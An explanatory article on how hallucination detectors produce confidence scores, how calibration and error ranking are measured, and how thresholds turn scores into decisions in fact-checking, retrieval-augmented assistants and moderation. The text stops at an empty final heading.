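# Confidence scores from hallucination detectors in fact-checking, retrieval-augmented assistants and content moderation

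## What is a confidence score, and where does it enter a fact-checking pipeline?

Language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so the wording gives readers little help in telling them apart. A hallucination detector is a method or model that estimates how likely a generated statement is to be wrong. Its output is usually a number from 0 to 1. When that number is the probability that an answer, a single claim or a verdict is correct, it is called a confidence score. If a detector outputs the probability of an error instead, subtracting it from 1 gives the confidence score. Other software then acts on the score, for example by searching for evidence, withholding the answer, labeling a post or sending the case to a person.

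A detector's score can lie between 0 and 1 without being a probability. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) calls many existing detector outputs heuristic scores. A heuristic score only has to rise and fall with correctness, which is enough for withholding the worst answers. A probability also lets software multiply the chance of a mistake by the harm it would cause and compare the result with the harm of giving no answer.

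### One question, from draft to action

Suppose someone asks an assistant who directed the film *Titanic* and who starred in it. An assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) first fetches documents for the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then drafts an answer saying that James Cameron directed the film and that it starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The draft is wrong about Pitt, since Leonardo DiCaprio played opposite Winslet. This draft is an example from Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, which documents a commercial service that scores how well a text agrees with a set of reference passages.

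A confidence score can exist as early as the draft stage. A language model assigns a probability to each token (roughly, each word) it writes, and a low probability on "Brad Pitt" would be a warning before any checking begins. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses a similar signal at the start of the pipeline. The model judges a claim from memory, and its confidence in that judgement determines whether the software runs a search.

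Next, the software splits the draft into claims that it can check one by one. The *Titanic* answer holds three: Cameron directed it, Pitt was in it, and Winslet was in it. Google's service treats each sentence as one claim, which gives two. Each claim also has to make sense alone, so a good splitter replaces "it" with the name of the film. Language models do this job fairly well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misreported the response, and 13 made sense only with the surrounding text. The sample is small, but even a few errors matter because a detector scores whatever claim it receives, and the score doesn't show that the claim was split badly.

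The next stage is the search for evidence. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, compared 16 language models on every stage of a pipeline like this one. Their software sends the original claim to Google Search, keeps the title and snippet of the top result, and has the model summarise whatever bears on the claim. They found marked discrepancies between models' accuracy on verdicts alone and their competence over the whole pipeline, which is a reason not to judge a fact-checker by its last step. A RAG assistant already has the documents, and the score at this stage measures relevance. For example, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies two similarities for each document, one between question and document and one between claim and document, and uses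 the highest product as the claim's score. Because similarity depends heavily on shared subject matter, a page listing the real cast could be quite similar to a claim that gets the cast wrong.

The verdict stage compares each claim with the evidence and picks a label, typically supported, refuted or unverifiable. A model that picks the label can also return a probability, which measures confidence in the label rather than in the claim. If a checker marks the Brad Pitt claim as refuted with a probability of 0.95, confidence in the verdict is 0.95, but confidence in the claim is at most 0.05.

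Google's service gives claims a support score instead. It finds a passage that supports the sentence about Cameron but none that supports the sentence about the cast. That sentence is right about Winslet, but the service requires the passages to support a claim in full. The answer as a whole gets 0.54. Google Cloud describes the overall score as a loose approximation of the share of claims that the passages support, which here is one of two. The score is not the probability that the answer is correct, since the answer is certainly wrong. Splitting the sentence about the cast into two claims would have made the share of supported claims two of three for the same text.

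In the last step, the system acts on the score. Google's service uses a threshold, 0.6 by default, to select which passages count as citations for a claim, and a chatbot can drop claims that have no citation. The AWS service described in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives the whole response one score for grounding in the source and another for relevance to the question. If both thresholds are set to 0.7, it blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either. For example, if the question is about the capital of Japan, a response that London is the capital of the UK can pass on grounding but fail on relevance. The same response can also get different scores in the service's two tiers, so AWS advises customers who switch tiers to retest their thresholds on their own data.

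### Faithful and factual

Both commercial checks compare an answer only with the supplied documents, so whether they check its truth depends on those documents. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) call a claim faithful if the retrieved documents entail it, and factual if it is true.

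A claim can be faithful but false, or factual but unfaithful. Suppose a retrieved page gives 1998 as the release year of *Titanic*. An answer that repeats the date is faithful to the page but false, since the film came out in 1997. If the assistant adds that Céline Dion sang the theme song, that claim is factual, but it is unfaithful to Google's two example passages because neither mentions her.

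Researchers have used the word hallucination for both failures. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how its meaning has changed. In machine translation it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and in summarisation it covered any unsupported passage, even a true one. It is now used more loosely for anything false. In their example, a model has a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count that as a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering might not. They propose stating, for every test, what counts as the truth, what the model could see of it, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. *HAD* (2025), which trains detection models, uses a wide definition that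 covers any output that appears credible but is either false or unfaithful to the material supplied.

The wide definition can hide a large gap between faithfulness and truth. Fadeeva and colleagues had Llama 3B Instruct, a small model, answer 76 questions with three Wikipedia passages for each, and split the answers into 1,782 claims. About 91% of the claims were true, 6% were false, and the rest were unverifiable. Only 37% were faithful to the passages, so more than half of all the claims were true but unsupported. A perfect faithfulness detector would have flagged about 63% of the claims, even though only 6% were false. The gap is surely due partly to the set-up, which used only three passages per question and many questions chosen for being hard, and better retrieval would narrow it. Still, a faithfulness score is a poor substitute for a truth score whenever the model draws on what it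 learned in training. Faithfulness may be exactly the right target for a bank's assistant that should answer only from the bank's own list of fees.

### Calibration and error ranking

Once it is clear what "correct" means, there are two separate ways for a confidence score to be good. One is calibration, the agreement between scores and outcomes: of the answers that get 0.8, about 80% are correct. Mbacke and colleagues write it as a condition on every score p that the detector can produce,

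$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

The other is error ranking, which is how well the scores place correct answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers are.

Suppose a detector scores ten answers, seven of which are correct. If it gives all ten a score of 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers with that score are correct, but its scores are useless for finding the three errors. A second detector gives each correct answer 0.99 and each wrong answer 0.95. It ranks the answers perfectly, and any threshold between the two scores removes exactly the errors. But its scores are badly off as probabilities, because every answer that scored 0.95 is wrong.

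The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into M groups, or bins, by score, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, |acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)|$$

In the formula, n is the number of answers, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of answers in that bin that are correct, and conf(B_m) is the bin's mean score. Both 0.95 and 0.99 fall in the top bin of ten. The mean score in that bin is (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.978 and the accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE is the difference, 0.278.

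The common measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The detector that gives right answers 0.99 and wrong ones 0.95 orders all 21 correctly, so its AUROC is 1. The constant detector ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

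| Score of the 7 right answers | Score of the 3 wrong answers | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.278 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.012 | 0 |

In the bottom row, every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, yet the ECE is close to zero because the formula compares averages within each bin and ignores the order inside it. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that an AUROC below 0.5 means the score is systematically inverted. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With bins narrow enough to separate 0.95 from 0.99, the ECE in the middle row becomes 0.292. Fadeeva and colleagues use ten bins and *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) uses fifteen, so small differences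 in ECE between papers mean little.

### What recalibration can repair

Poor calibration is often cheap to fix if someone has labelled a sample of answers as right or wrong. Temperature scaling does it with a single number, T. It converts the score p to log-odds, divides by T, and converts back, in the form that *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gives for yes-or-no scores:

$$p' = \sigma\left(\frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p}}{T}\right)$$

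where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which is the usual need, since raw scores tend to run too high. With T = 5.5, the scores of 0.99 and 0.95 in the ten-answer example become about 0.70 and 0.63, and the ECE drops from 0.278 to about 0.02. The wrong answers still get 0.63. Temperature scaling cannot carry a score across 0.5, however large T is.

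Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the labelled answers by score and uses least squares to fit a step function that never decreases. Wherever a lower-scoring group is right more often than the next group up, the method merges the two and gives both their joint accuracy. On the same ten answers, it would map 0.95 to 0 and 0.99 to 1. That fits the outcomes perfectly, but ten answers are too few for a reliable curve. Either method should be tested on answers that weren't used to fit it. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, for example, fits T on a random half of its labelled questions, measures ECE on the other half, and repeats this 20 times.

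Isotonic regression can reduce ECE a lot. Fadeeva and colleagues built a detector that combines a score for faithfulness with two scores for truth. On Llama 3B's long answers, applying isotonic regression to the truth scores reduced the detector's ECE from 0.44 to 0.02. The AUROC only rose from 0.646 to 0.653, so the detector was still about as bad at picking out false claims. A constant score of 0.94 would also have had an ECE near zero, because about 94% of the claims that could be settled either way were true. The method doesn't always reduce ECE this much. In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), it reduced the ECE from 0.325 to 0.164, which still leaves scores about 16 percentage points away from accuracy on average.

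AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher score. Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, so it preserves the order of every pair and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can turn a pair into a tie, which may shift the AUROC slightly in either direction, but it cannot reverse a wrongly ordered pair. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports such ties, along with a fall in ECE from 0.096 to 0.063 after fitting on 100 labelled examples.

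So when labels are available, ranking is the property to look for in a detector. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), a study of models that describe the internal states of other models, found that nearly every scoring method had a low ECE after fitting on labels, including methods whose raw confidence had been higher for wrong answers. A calibrator can achieve a low ECE by making a bad score nearly constant, like that of the all-0.7 detector. In the ten-answer example, the detector with the ECE of 0.278 is the better choice if someone labels enough answers to recalibrate it. Without labels, a user who takes its 0.95 literally will accept all three errors.

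Ranking answers more accurately requires information beyond the existing scores. Mbacke and colleagues train a small classifier that combines those scores with the model's record on similar past questions. Two answers with the same raw score can then receive different final scores, because the model has usually been right about one kind of question and wrong about the other.

### False alarms and misses

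When software applies a threshold to the scores, it either flags or passes each item. The detector can make two kinds of error: false alarms, where an acceptable item is flagged, and misses, where an item that should have been flagged is passed. A single accuracy figure may not show which error is more common.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares decision models, which pick one of several fixed labels and return a probability for each without writing text, with gpt-6-sol, a generative model from OpenAI. On 2,675 responses that might contradict or go beyond their source documents, the decision model pplx and gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated responses caught and the share of clean responses passed.) However, pplx raised false alarms on 3.2% of the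 clean responses (roughly 55) and missed 31.5% of the hallucinated ones (roughly 300), while gpt-6-sol raised false alarms on 28.8% (roughly 500) and missed 5.9% (roughly 55). A newsroom that checks every flag by hand would want pplx, and a medical assistant that must not let errors through would want gpt-6-sol, but balanced accuracy would not help either of them choose. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, within limits set by how well the model's scores rank hallucinated responses above clean ones.

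### Scores for harm

Content moderation systems produce scores that look the same, but these usually rate the type of content rather than its accuracy. The service in OpenAI's *Moderation* returns a number from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence, to express the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. A still from a war film gets 0.86 for violence. A polite post with the wrong date for an election could score near zero in every category, and an accurate description of a massacre could score high. Even a model's refusal to help with something dangerous can trigger a flag if it discusses the danger.

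The same tests apply to moderation scores if "correct" means that the content breaks the rule or belongs in the category. About 80% of posts with a violence score of 0.8 should be violent by the platform's definition, and violent posts should score higher than the others. Recalibration also works. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models as moderators, a single temperature cut the ECE of Gemma-2-9B from 0.169 to 0.037. The improvement may not last if the model changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its scores and warns customers that policies built on them may need recalibration.

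Moderation scores can fail to rank content well, and adjusting the temperature cannot fix this. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a moderation model that outputs only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. The label-only model had an ECE of 4.3%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so nearly all items tied with many others, and a threshold could not separate the tied items. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless content, a normal limit for a live service, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

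## How do hallucination detectors produce scores, and how accurate are they?

Some hallucination detectors calculate scores from the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own words. Some give the model the same question again and compare the answers, and others prompt it to state its confidence. Probes use the model's internal activations. The remaining detectors use a second model to check the finished text. The choice often depends on access, since a company that rents a model over the internet can get its text and sometimes its token probabilities, but not its activations.

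### Token probabilities

Token probabilities cost almost nothing, because the model computes them anyway as it writes. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.216. Products shrink as answers get longer, so most detectors average over the tokens. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detectors, use perplexity:

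$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right)$$

where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability of token t. The three tokens give a perplexity of 1.67. Its inverse is 0.6, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. That looks like a confidence score, but it measures how predictable the wording was. A model can be certain of a fact and still spread its probability over many phrasings of it, which makes the answer look doubtful. In a long answer, the average can also hide one improbable name among dozens of predictable words.

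### Agreement among repeated samples

Sampling methods assume that a model that has learned the answer to a question will give it consistently. SelfCheckGPT, introduced in 2023, needs only the model's text. In one of the two versions that OpenHalDet tests, the model writes five more answers to the same question. A second, smaller model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts each sentence of the original. The detector averages the five probabilities for each sentence and uses the highest average as the response's score. The score indicates likely error, so a high value means low confidence in the response.

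The difficulty with comparing samples is that two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Take the question of who starred opposite Kate Winslet in *Titanic*, and suppose that the model gives these five answers:

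1. Leonardo DiCaprio.
2. It was Leonardo DiCaprio.
3. DiCaprio played opposite her.
4. Brad Pitt.
5. Johnny Depp.

Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The first three entail one another, and the last two stand alone. The groups hold 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 of the answers, so the semantic entropy, using natural logarithms, is

$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

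The entropy would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning, and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five had different meanings. Without the grouping, the entropy in this example would also be 1.61, because no two of the five answers are worded identically. This discrete version of the method only counts answers. The full version weights each group by the probabilities that the model assigned to its members. Both versions produce an entropy, which can exceed 1, so software that needs a confidence score has to fit a calibrator to labelled answers first.

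Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of tasks and models, with ten samples per question. Its AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. The grouping step causes some mistakes. In one case, the model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one sample and to 1 October 1998 in others. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

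### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method shows the model its own answer and asks how confident it is that the answer is correct, as a number between 0 and 1. This works with any chatbot, and the reply takes about three tokens. A variant called self-evaluation asks the model whether its answer is correct and, if the interface allows, reads the probability the model assigned to that verdict. Stated confidence is usually higher than actual accuracy unless the model has been trained to make the two match.

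Training can change this. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model for the confidence p that it stated after each answer. The reward was 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is q, the expected reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) + (1-q)(-p^2) = 2pq - p^2$$

which is highest at p = q. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.9 earns −0.27 on average and a stated confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09. The training cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, 88.6% of the model's wrong answers came with a confidence above 0.7, and afterwards 3.9% did. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this method, and it requires questions with known answers.

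### Probes on internal activations

As a model generates text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict errors from these activations. To build one, a developer collects answers, labels each as right or wrong, records the activations, and trains the classifier on them. SAPLMA, a probe from 2023, uses a small neural network as its classifier. In OpenHalDet, SAPLMA scored a new answer in less than a millisecond once the activations were available.

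Probes can also replace slower methods. A semantic entropy probe learns to predict the entropy that repeated sampling would give, so the model has to generate extra answers only while the probe is being trained. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites such probes, and newer ones for long texts, as a way to avoid the extra computation of sampling.

Labels help a probe but also limit it, because it learns what errors look like on its training questions. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe on one dataset and used it on another, its performance dropped. Semantic entropy didn't have this problem because it needs no training.

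### A second model as the checker

An entailment model takes two texts and returns the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first text is the evidence and the second is a claim, the probability of entailment can serve as a confidence score for the claim's faithfulness to the evidence. For example, a sentence saying that DiCaprio and Winslet star in *Titanic* entails that Winslet was in the film. The model could label the claim that Brad Pitt was in it "neither", because the sentence doesn't rule out a third star, and a system that flags only contradictions would then miss the claim. Entailment models are small and fast, but many accept only short passages. The one in OpenHalDet cuts off its input after 512 tokens.

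A language model acting as a judge can do the same job. It receives the question, the answer, any evidence and a written criterion, and it returns a verdict, often with a stated probability. The same judge can be used for a different task by changing the criterion. But as *HalluScan* (2026) notes, a judge can itself hallucinate, and it costs far more to run.

Decision models, which pick from fixed labels without writing text, are meant to be the cheap alternative. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared one of them, JEV, with GPT-6 Astra. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements and took a median of 0.15 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra cost about $12 and took 1.89 seconds. On 3,000 short answers with evidence supplied, JEV was right 87.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 88.4%. Both figures are probably too low, because some of the benchmark's labels are faulty. A person who didn't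 know the labels re-examined 26 of the items on which both models had been marked wrong, and in 24 of them the evidence didn't support the label.

JEV did well when the verdict was evident from the text, but badly when it required reasoning. On logic puzzles it scored 68.4%, against 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra. None of the judges tested on free prose was usable without a reference text. On 200 general responses, half of which contained hallucinations, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels between 53.5% and 56% of the time, though their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96.

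### What OpenHalDet found

Researchers usually test a new detector on a few datasets they chose themselves, which makes results hard to compare across papers. OpenHalDet runs the 16 detectors on the same answers. Its 17 datasets cover six kinds of question answering, retrieval-augmented answers, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool calls and multilingual reading. Four small open-weight models wrote the answers: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer by comparing it with reference answers, so its labelling mistakes also count against the detectors. The benchmark leaves out noncommittal answers and doesn't include decision models.

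The table gives results for six of the methods. The AUROC column shows the lowest and highest average among the four models. The times are for up to 100 answers from Llama-3.2-3B and include generating extra text.

| Method | What it needs | Seconds | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 4.5 | 0.65–0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | Five more answers | 441 | 0.62–0.70 |
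| Semantic entropy | Five more answers and their probabilities | 444 | 0.58–0.62 |
| Stated confidence | One short reply | 11 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Self-evaluation | One longer reply | 174 | 0.67–0.72 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | Activations and labelled answers | 4.6 | 0.73–0.78 |

The best detector for each of the four models was either SAPLMA or MIND, both of which are probes on hidden states. Both had trained on labelled answers from the same datasets that supplied the test questions, which is the most favourable condition for a probe. CCS also uses activations but learns without labels, by looking for a direction that treats a statement and its negation consistently, and it scored only 0.57 to 0.60. On Llama-3.2-3B, detectors averaged 0.66 whether they used text, token probabilities or activations.

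In OpenHalDet, sampling took about a hundred times as long as perplexity, yet semantic entropy, which relies on sampling, scored lower than perplexity on all four models. It also scored far below the 0.790 in the founding paper. OpenHalDet used five samples instead of ten and a smaller entailment model for the grouping, and either change could have lowered the scores. The type of task seems to matter too. On trivia questions, which the founding paper also used, semantic entropy still scored between 0.71 and 0.79. On school mathematics it scored 0.50 to 0.55, close to guessing, probably because two worked solutions rarely entail each other even when they reach the same result.

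The detectors' rankings changed with the model and the task. The semantic entropy probe came third on Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.78, but ninth on Qwen3-8B, with 0.62. SAPLMA reached 0.93 on tool calls by Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.68 on multilingual reading with Llama-3.2-3B, where plain perplexity reached 0.79. No detector reached 0.70 on summaries with any of the four models.

Model size can also change which detector scores higher. On the seven datasets answered by Llama-3.3-70B, stated confidence averaged 0.71 and the better version of SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.67. With Llama-3.1-8B on the same datasets, SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.74 and stated confidence averaged 0.68. A team that picks a detector from a published ranking should therefore expect to retest it on its own model and kind of text.

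### Five decision models against gpt-6-sol

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, by Liu and colleagues, does for decision models roughly what OpenHalDet does for the older methods. It tests five of them, each from a different company, on 9,852 items from six datasets. The items fall into five types of hallucination:

- Factual contradiction: a claim conflicts with known facts, such as the wrong number of countries that use the euro.
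- Factual fabrication: the response invents something or overclaims, for example by listing a "chromoflare device" among the great inventions of the 20th century.
- Context inconsistency: the response contradicts the supplied text or goes beyond it.
- Logical inconsistency: the text contradicts itself.
- Instruction inconsistency: the response breaks an explicit instruction, such as a ban on spaces.

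Every model got the same text and criterion and had to classify whether the response contained that type of error. The generative model gpt-6-sol also had to output a probability for each label, without an explanation. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50.

| Type | Items | jev | d1 | clef | pplx | gpt-6-luna | gpt-6-sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
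| Factual contradiction | 1,621 | 75.0 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 78.9 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Factual fabrication | 1,616 | 80.7 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| Context inconsistency | 2,675 | 82.5 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 82.7 |
| Logical inconsistency | 1,646 | 69.0 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
| Instruction inconsistency | 2,294 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 71.1 | 54.2 | 78.9 |

The best decision model matches gpt-6-sol on fabrication and context, but is slightly behind on contradicted facts and 4 to 8 points behind on logic and instructions. Judging all the items cost $30.80 with gpt-6-sol and $0.21 with pplx.

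The figures for factual errors depend heavily on where the errors came from. In one of the two source datasets, GPT-4o had inserted a single error into each faulty response. In the other, people had marked errors that ChatGPT and Llama made naturally. pplx scored 94.8% on inserted fabrications and 63.8% on natural ones. No judge, including gpt-6-sol, scored above 71% on natural errors of either factual type. The lower figures are the better guide to how a detector would perform in use, because the errors an assistant makes are natural ones.

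The three detectors have nearly equal scores on context inconsistency, but their rates of misses and false alarms are very different. As the first section described, pplx rarely raises a false alarm but misses almost a third of the hallucinated responses, while gpt-6-sol misses few but often raises false alarms. jev falls in between, missing 20.6% of the hallucinated responses and raising false alarms on 14.4% of the clean ones. pplx is more likely to miss responses with few errors. It caught 96% of the responses with three or more unsupported passages but only 57% of those with one, while gpt-6-sol caught 91% of those with one. The balanced accuracy of pplx was 54% on responses written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 85% on those from Llama 2 models. If newer models make fewer and subtler errors, pplx may do worse on them than its overall score suggests.

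All five decision models were overconfident on average, but four were less so than gpt-6-sol. Those four had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.083 and 0.136, compared with 0.157 for gpt-6-sol and 0.187 for gpt-6-luna, the fifth decision model. Of gpt-6-sol's errors, 69% had a confidence of 0.9 or above, compared with 47% for gpt-6-luna and between 10% and 30% for the other four. High confidence from gpt-6-sol carries little information because 88% of all its verdicts were at that level. Part of the difference may arise because gpt-6-sol states its probabilities in words, while the decision models return theirs directly.

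For the decision models, confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues used these confidence scores to build a cascade. For each type of error, they ranked the decision models by balanced accuracy and had the best one judge every item. The verdicts it was least confident in went to the second-best model, which could pass its own least confident cases to a third. They tried passing on between 0% and 50% of items at each step. For context inconsistency, the best setting had pplx decide 80% of the items and jev the other 20%.

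The cascade raised balanced accuracy to 82.2% on contradicted facts and 84.6% on both fabrications and context, gains of 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single decision model. It also scored 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than gpt-6-sol, at 1.2% to 3.3% of the cost. However, the researchers had picked the best settings on the same items they used for scoring. When they chose the settings on four fifths of the items and tested them on the remaining fifth, the results dropped by up to half a point. The gains over the best single model held up, but the lead over gpt-6-sol was no longer statistically clear. It is therefore fair to say that the cascade is as accurate as gpt-6-sol on these three types, but not that it is more accurate.

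The cascade barely helped with the other two types. On logical inconsistency, the best setting passed no items to another model. On instruction inconsistency, the cascade gained 0.7 points but remained 7.1 points behind gpt-6-sol. Passing a doubtful case to another model only helps if that model makes different mistakes, and on logical inconsistency, the error sets of pplx and every other decision model overlapped by more than half.

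Adding a stronger model at the end of the chain can help with such cases, but it costs more. Li, Miao and colleagues had JEV send its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra on a hard benchmark where the judge picks the correct answer from two. This closed 94% of the gap between the two models, but JEV had to send 65% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra.

### Why confident, consistent errors escape

If the model in the *Titanic* example had answered "Brad Pitt" all five times, the answers would form a single group, the semantic entropy would be 0, and the detector would report its highest possible confidence in a wrong answer. Sampling misses errors that the model repeats, because it measures only how much the answers vary. A model that gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.95 has a 77% chance of giving it in all five samples. Token probabilities miss such errors too, since 0.95 is a high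 probability whether the answer is true or false.

Farquhar and colleagues' method is designed to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. They exclude errors that a model has learned from bad training data and repeats consistently. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) calls these consistent errors systematic, and *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls them stubborn. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) calls them "ghost" hallucinations, as opposed to "flickering" ones, and reports that they were harder to detect both by comparing samples and by using a signal from within a single run.

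Such errors are common in at least some models. In one set of errors examined in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% persisted through ten resamplings. The same paper tested whether detectors could pick out the wrong answers among those to which the model had given an average probability of at least 0.95. Agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.535 on Mistral-7B and 0.516 on Qwen-8B, barely better than guessing. A measure of how the model's final layer spreads probability over the whole vocabulary did better, at 0.686 and 0.732. Even when one token has 95% of the probability, the other 5% can be on a single alternative or spread over hundreds, and that difference carries some information. A detector with this accuracy would still miss many confident errors.

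Another option is to reword the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) sorts confident errors by whether any rewording produces the right answer. If one does, the model has the knowledge, and comparing answers across rewordings can expose the mistake. If none does, the paper recommends using signals from inside the model. (It calls this second group "confabulation", which is almost the reverse of the earlier meaning.) *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* argues, however, that methods that read activations as a static snapshot also fail on stubborn errors. The results for Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B suggest that an internal signal exists but is weak.

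Labels and outside evidence add information that the model's own uncertainty doesn't contain. A probe can learn to recognise a systematic error if its training data included similar ones, and an entailment model can reject "Brad Pitt" if it has the right cast list. A second language model is less sure to help, because it may have learned the same falsehood. In the comparison by Li, Miao and colleagues, JEV gave its verdict a probability of 1 on 2,332 items. About 50 of those verdicts were wrong according to the labels, though some of the labels are surely faulty. GPT-6 Astra disagreed with JEV about correctness on only two of the 2,332 items.

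## How does a score become a decision?

A confidence score changes what a reader sees only when software compares it with a threshold. Many systems ship with a default such as 0.5 or 0.6, but the best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, how much harm giving no answer would do, and how much time and money it would take to have a person check.

### Setting a threshold from costs

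Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and withholding the answer earns 0. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)c$$

which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for an error is four times the reward for a right answer, c is 4 and the assistant should answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.8. With c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with c = 9 it is 0.9. C. K. Chow published an optimal rule of this kind in 1970, for recognition systems that could reject an input.

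Withholding an answer can do harm, because the user may turn to a worse source. If withholding loses s points, the threshold drops to (c − s)/(1 + c), which is 0.6 when c = 4 and s = 1.

The rule only works if the scores are probabilities. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested it on OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, with self-evaluation as the score and a penalty of 3, so the threshold was 0.75. With the raw scores, the rule lost 0.89 points per question, far worse than never answering. After recalibration on 100 labelled answers, the result was still slightly negative. With 200 labels the rule gained 0.02 points per question, and with 2,540 it gained 0.04.

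Many systems can also refer the case to a person. Let E be the cost of an error that reaches the reader and r the cost of a review. Publishing an answer with confidence p without review costs (1 − p)E on average, so referral is worthwhile when (1 − p)E is greater than r. For example, if an error costs $200 and a review costs $10, referral is worthwhile for every answer with a confidence below 0.95.

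That calculation assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer gets a share e of cases wrong, a referral costs r + eE, and the condition becomes

$$p < 1 - e - \frac{r}{E}$$

If the reviewer has a 5% error rate, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The value of e should be the reviewer's error rate on the cases that the software refers for review, which are probably harder than average. If that rate is 20%, the threshold is 0.75, and reviewing an answer that scored 0.85 would do more harm than good.

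### Should tests penalise wrong answers?

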